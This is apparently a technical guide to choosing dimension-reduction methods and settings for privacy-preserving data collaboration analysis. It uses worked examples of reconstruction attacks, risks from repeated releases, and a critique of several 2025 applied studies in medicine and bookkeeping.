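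When patients were split randomly among simulated hospitals, collaborations of five or more hospitals beat a single hospital on every measure, unless they used locality preserving projections, a linear method that keeps neighbouring records close together. When each hospital had a different kind of patient, the collaboration still came closer to the pooled estimate of the drugs' effect. But for one of the two drugs, each of the three hospitals matched treated and untreated patients more closely on its own than any version of the collaboration did.

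To check whether the stand-in is suitable, a party can compare it with its private data on local accuracy and on the share of variance that PCA keeps at each *q*. Doubling values of *q*, such as 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, are a reasonable start. A party with 100 records should also fit its test maps to 100 stand-in records, because maps fitted to thousands would give misleading estimates of both accuracy and risk.

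### Step 5: align the candidates

The alignment method has to suit the reduction method, which usually means matrices for PCA and flexible functions for UMAP. If the parties tested UMAP only with matrices, they would reject it for errors that the alignment caused. To check an alignment, they can hold back a tenth of the stand-in anchors, align on the rest, and measure how closely the different versions of each held-back anchor agree.

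A less obvious mistake can arise because PCA normally subtracts each party's own average, which shifts the uploads by different amounts. Suppose party 1's average is 50 and party 2's is 40. The anchor values 45 and 60 become −5 and 10 at party 1, and 5 and 20 at party 2. Subtracting 10 from party 2's values makes them match party 1's, but no single multiplier does.

Kawamata, Kamijo and colleagues (2025), in *A new type of federated clustering*, allow for this by adding a column of ones to each party's compressed anchors before calculating the alignment maps. The maps can then shift the data as well as multiply them. In preliminary tests, this produced better clusters (groups of similar records).

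### Step 6: attack the candidates

For every candidate above the accuracy floor, the party tries to reconstruct its own records from the reduced data, using all the anchors. It should try at least the matrix calculation and a learned decoder, and also a generator if the records are images. It then examines the records with the lowest reconstruction error, because the average error can be high even when some patients' records are reconstructed accurately.

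The party can check the attack on PCA with one dimension fewer than the number of records, where an attacker with the map and the average should rebuild the records almost perfectly. If the attack fails there, it has a fault, and its poor scores elsewhere are not evidence of safety.

After choosing a candidate, the party fits the real map to its private records and repeats the attack on them before uploading. If the most exposed record exceeds the risk ceiling, the party can lower *q*, leave the record out or add other protection.

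### A decision with published scores

The Fashion-MNIST scores that Suetake and colleagues published, given in the comparison of PCA, kernel PCA and UMAP, are enough for one worked example. Suppose ten parties each hold 100 clothing images, accept a label-match rate of at most 50%, and align with KTI and TSL.

This excludes PCA at *q* = 16 (55.7%) and *q* = 64 (68.7%). Seven of the nine settings remain:

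| Allowed setting | Accuracy | Label-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA, *q* = 64 | 71.7% | 45.4% |
| Kernel PCA, *q* = 16 | 68.4% | 32.6% |
| UMAP, *q* = 64 | 61.7% | 18.9% |
| UMAP, *q* = 16 | 60.7% | 22.0% |
| PCA, *q* = 4 | 57.3% | 21.1% |
| UMAP, *q* = 4 | 52.7% | 15.1% |
| Kernel PCA, *q* = 4 | 48.9% | 14.2% |

The parties would choose kernel PCA at *q* = 64. The margin of error on its label-match rate is 1.3 points, so the rate is clearly below the ceiling.

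With a ceiling of 60%, PCA at *q* = 16 becomes available but is no more accurate with this alignment, so the choice stays the same. At 40% the parties would switch to kernel PCA at *q* = 16 and lose 3.3 points of accuracy. At 30% they would switch to UMAP at *q* = 64 and lose another 6.7. At 20% the choice depends on whether the whole margin of error has to stay under the ceiling. UMAP at *q* = 64 has a measured rate of 18.9%, but its margin reaches 21%. If that rules it out, the best remaining setting is UMAP at *q* = 4, with only 52.7% accuracy.

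The chosen setting is 4.6 points below the ceiling, or 16 of the 350 rebuilt images, so a stronger attack that made 17 more images recognisable would rule it out. Such an improvement seems likely, because the published attacks used only 300 anchors from three classes. Kernel PCA at *q* = 16 would stay within the ceiling even if 60 more images became recognisable.

An attacker with all the anchors and their class labels could return a typical picture of each record's predicted class. The label-match rate would then be roughly as high as the joint model's accuracy. Only kernel PCA at *q* = 4 would keep that rate under 50%, and a party could probably reach higher accuracy alone. Against this attacker, limiting the label-match rate would in effect limit accuracy too. The parties would need a measure that compares each rebuilt image with its original, and the published scores do not include one.

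Sharing gains a party less when its local baseline is higher. With the same classifier, a party with 100 images probably reaches at most about 65.6% alone. Kernel PCA at *q* = 64 beats that by 6.1 points, but UMAP may not beat it, so not sharing could be the right decision under a 30% ceiling. A party whose own model reached 73% should not join under any ceiling, since the most accurate published setting reached 72.5%.

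### Step 7: release each record once

Uploading the same records again under a new map can undo the protection of both maps. Suppose a patient has four laboratory values, (7, 3, 5, 1), and the party sends the analyst the sum of the first two, 10, and the sum of the last two, 6. An attacker who knows these sums and the map but nothing else about the patient would choose the matching record with the smallest sum of squares, (5, 5, 3, 3), which is wrong by 2 in every value.

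Later the party sends the same patient under a second map, which takes differences instead of sums, and the analyst receives 4 and 4. An attacker who knows both maps now has four equations:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 10 
*x*₃ + *x*₄ = 6 
*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 4 
*x*₃ − *x*₄ = 4

Adding the first and third gives 2*x*₁ = 14, so *x*₁ = 7 and *x*₂ = 3. The other two give *x*₃ = 5 and *x*₄ = 1. Each release kept two of the four dimensions, but together they are enough to recover the whole record.

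In general, the attacker learns as many dimensions as the side-by-side matrix [*F*₁ *F*₂] has independent columns. If each matrix has *q* columns, this number is between *q* and 2*q*, and never more than the number of features. If the second map only mixes the same columns with a new secret rotation, the total stays at *q*. If a party sends 4 PCA components and later 16 from the same fit, the total is 16, because the 16 include the first 4.

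Refitting PCA after new patients arrive can expose patients' original values, even if the directions hardly move. Suppose the first map keeps *x*₁ and the refitted one keeps *x*₁ + 0.01*x*₂. The analyst receives 7 and 7.03 for the same patient, and an attacker who knows both maps divides the difference by 0.01 to get *x*₂ = 3. The attacker needs precise weights for this, which a full anchor leak supplies. Rounding the uploads to one decimal place would hide the difference here, but not if the map had moved further.

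A second release can also happen by accident:

- A party joins another collaboration with the same records, and the two analysts compare uploads or a thief copies both.
- A party tries several settings on real data by uploading each one.
- A party reruns UMAP with a new random start. The equations don't apply to UMAP, but an attacker could train a decoder on both layouts at once.

Shuffling the rows between uploads does not reliably help. If the two maps share a direction, each patient has the same value along it in both uploads. An attacker who knows the maps can use that value to match the rows. Adding fresh noise to each upload doesn't solve the problem either, because averaging two noisy copies of a number cuts the typical error by about 30%.

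To add patients safely, a party should apply its old map to the new records and upload only the results. Before any upload, it should check its log of earlier releases for the same records. If the old map has leaked, the party needs a new map and new anchors for the new patients, and should leave the old records out of the upload.

### Step 8: review when parties or data change

When a new party joins, the others don't need to upload anything again. The new party compresses the same anchors, and the analyst recalculates the alignment. But each new party is one more organisation that holds the original anchors and could leak them. At the 2% chance per party assumed earlier, growing from ten parties to fifteen raises the chance of at least one leak from 18% to 26%. Existing parties should reconsider whether they accept the higher risk.

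The comparison with local training also changes as a party collects more data. A random forest trained on 6,400 original clothing images reached 84.4% accuracy, far above any joint result in the example. A party that collects that many similar images no longer needs a collaboration of that size. Each review should therefore repeat the local test and rerun the attack with current tools. After a bad result, the parties can't recall old uploads, but they can stop new ones. They can also agree in advance that the analyst must then delete the data it holds.

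### How applied studies chose

Four applied studies from 2025 show how researchers choose a method and dimension in practice. All four compared their results with local and pooled analysis, but none tried to reconstruct records.

| Study | Task | Method | Retained dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakayama and colleagues | Effect of two drugs | PCA, locality preserving projections, autoencoder, bootstrap | 21 of 22 |
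| Toyoda and colleagues | Survival curves | PCA | 2 per party on synthetic data, not stated for five medical datasets |
| Kawamata and colleagues | Clustering | Standardisation, then PCA | One fewer than the party's features |
| Mashiko and colleagues | Suspicious bookkeeping entries | PCA | One fewer than the columns |

All four studies argued that the records are safe because the map stays secret, and all but the bookkeeping study added that a reduction loses information even if the map leaks. Sugawara and colleagues also relied on secret maps in 2026, while noting that others had added noise. The argument about lost information is weak when a party drops only one dimension.

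Nakayama and colleagues compared methods most carefully, but only on the quality of the estimates, and found none best overall. Their bootstrap method reduces the data using labels. It repeatedly fits a logistic regression to a random part of the party's records to predict who received the drug, and uses each set of coefficients as one column of the map. A few such columns might have kept what the analysis needed while revealing little else. But the study always kept 21 columns in total, so an attacker with the map would know nearly everything about each patient, whichever linear method produced the columns. An attacker would need only 23 leaked anchors to find the map.

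The anchors were random numbers between the lowest and highest value of each column. Real hospitals using this method would have to tell each other those extremes, such as the age of their oldest patient. Using published reference ranges instead would avoid this disclosure.

Reducing the dimension by one can also remove very different shares of a party's dimensions. Kawamata and colleagues divided the columns of each dataset between two groups of parties. On a flower dataset with four features, each party had two and kept one, a reduction of half. On handwritten digits, each party had eight and kept seven, a reduction of one eighth.

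They judged their method by how closely its results matched those from clustering the pooled data, which is a poor target when the pooled results are themselves inaccurate. On a banknote dataset, agreement with the true groups (1 is perfect) was 0.048 for pooled data, 0.047 for their method and 0.129 for a party clustering its own data alone. The local score varied widely and covered only that party's records, so the comparison is rough. Still, a party that required a minimum accuracy would have had no reason to join.

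In the bookkeeping study, dropping one dimension removed no information. Mashiko and colleagues gave every account its own column, with a 1 for the account an entry uses and 0 elsewhere. Each entry has exactly one debit account, so the debit columns always add up to 1, and any one of them can be calculated from the others. The same is true of the credit columns. The data therefore have at least two directions with no variance, and PCA discards one of these first. Anyone with the map and the clinic's average could rebuild every entry exactly.

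A much smaller *q* might not hide the accounts either. The clinic with the most accounts used 74 for debits and 67 for credits, which makes 4,958 possible pairs. An attacker with the map could try every pair, find the best-fitting amount for each, and keep the closest match. Mashiko and colleagues call for more research on whether PCA protects such sparse data. A clinic could test this on its own books by running the step 6 attack before uploading anything.
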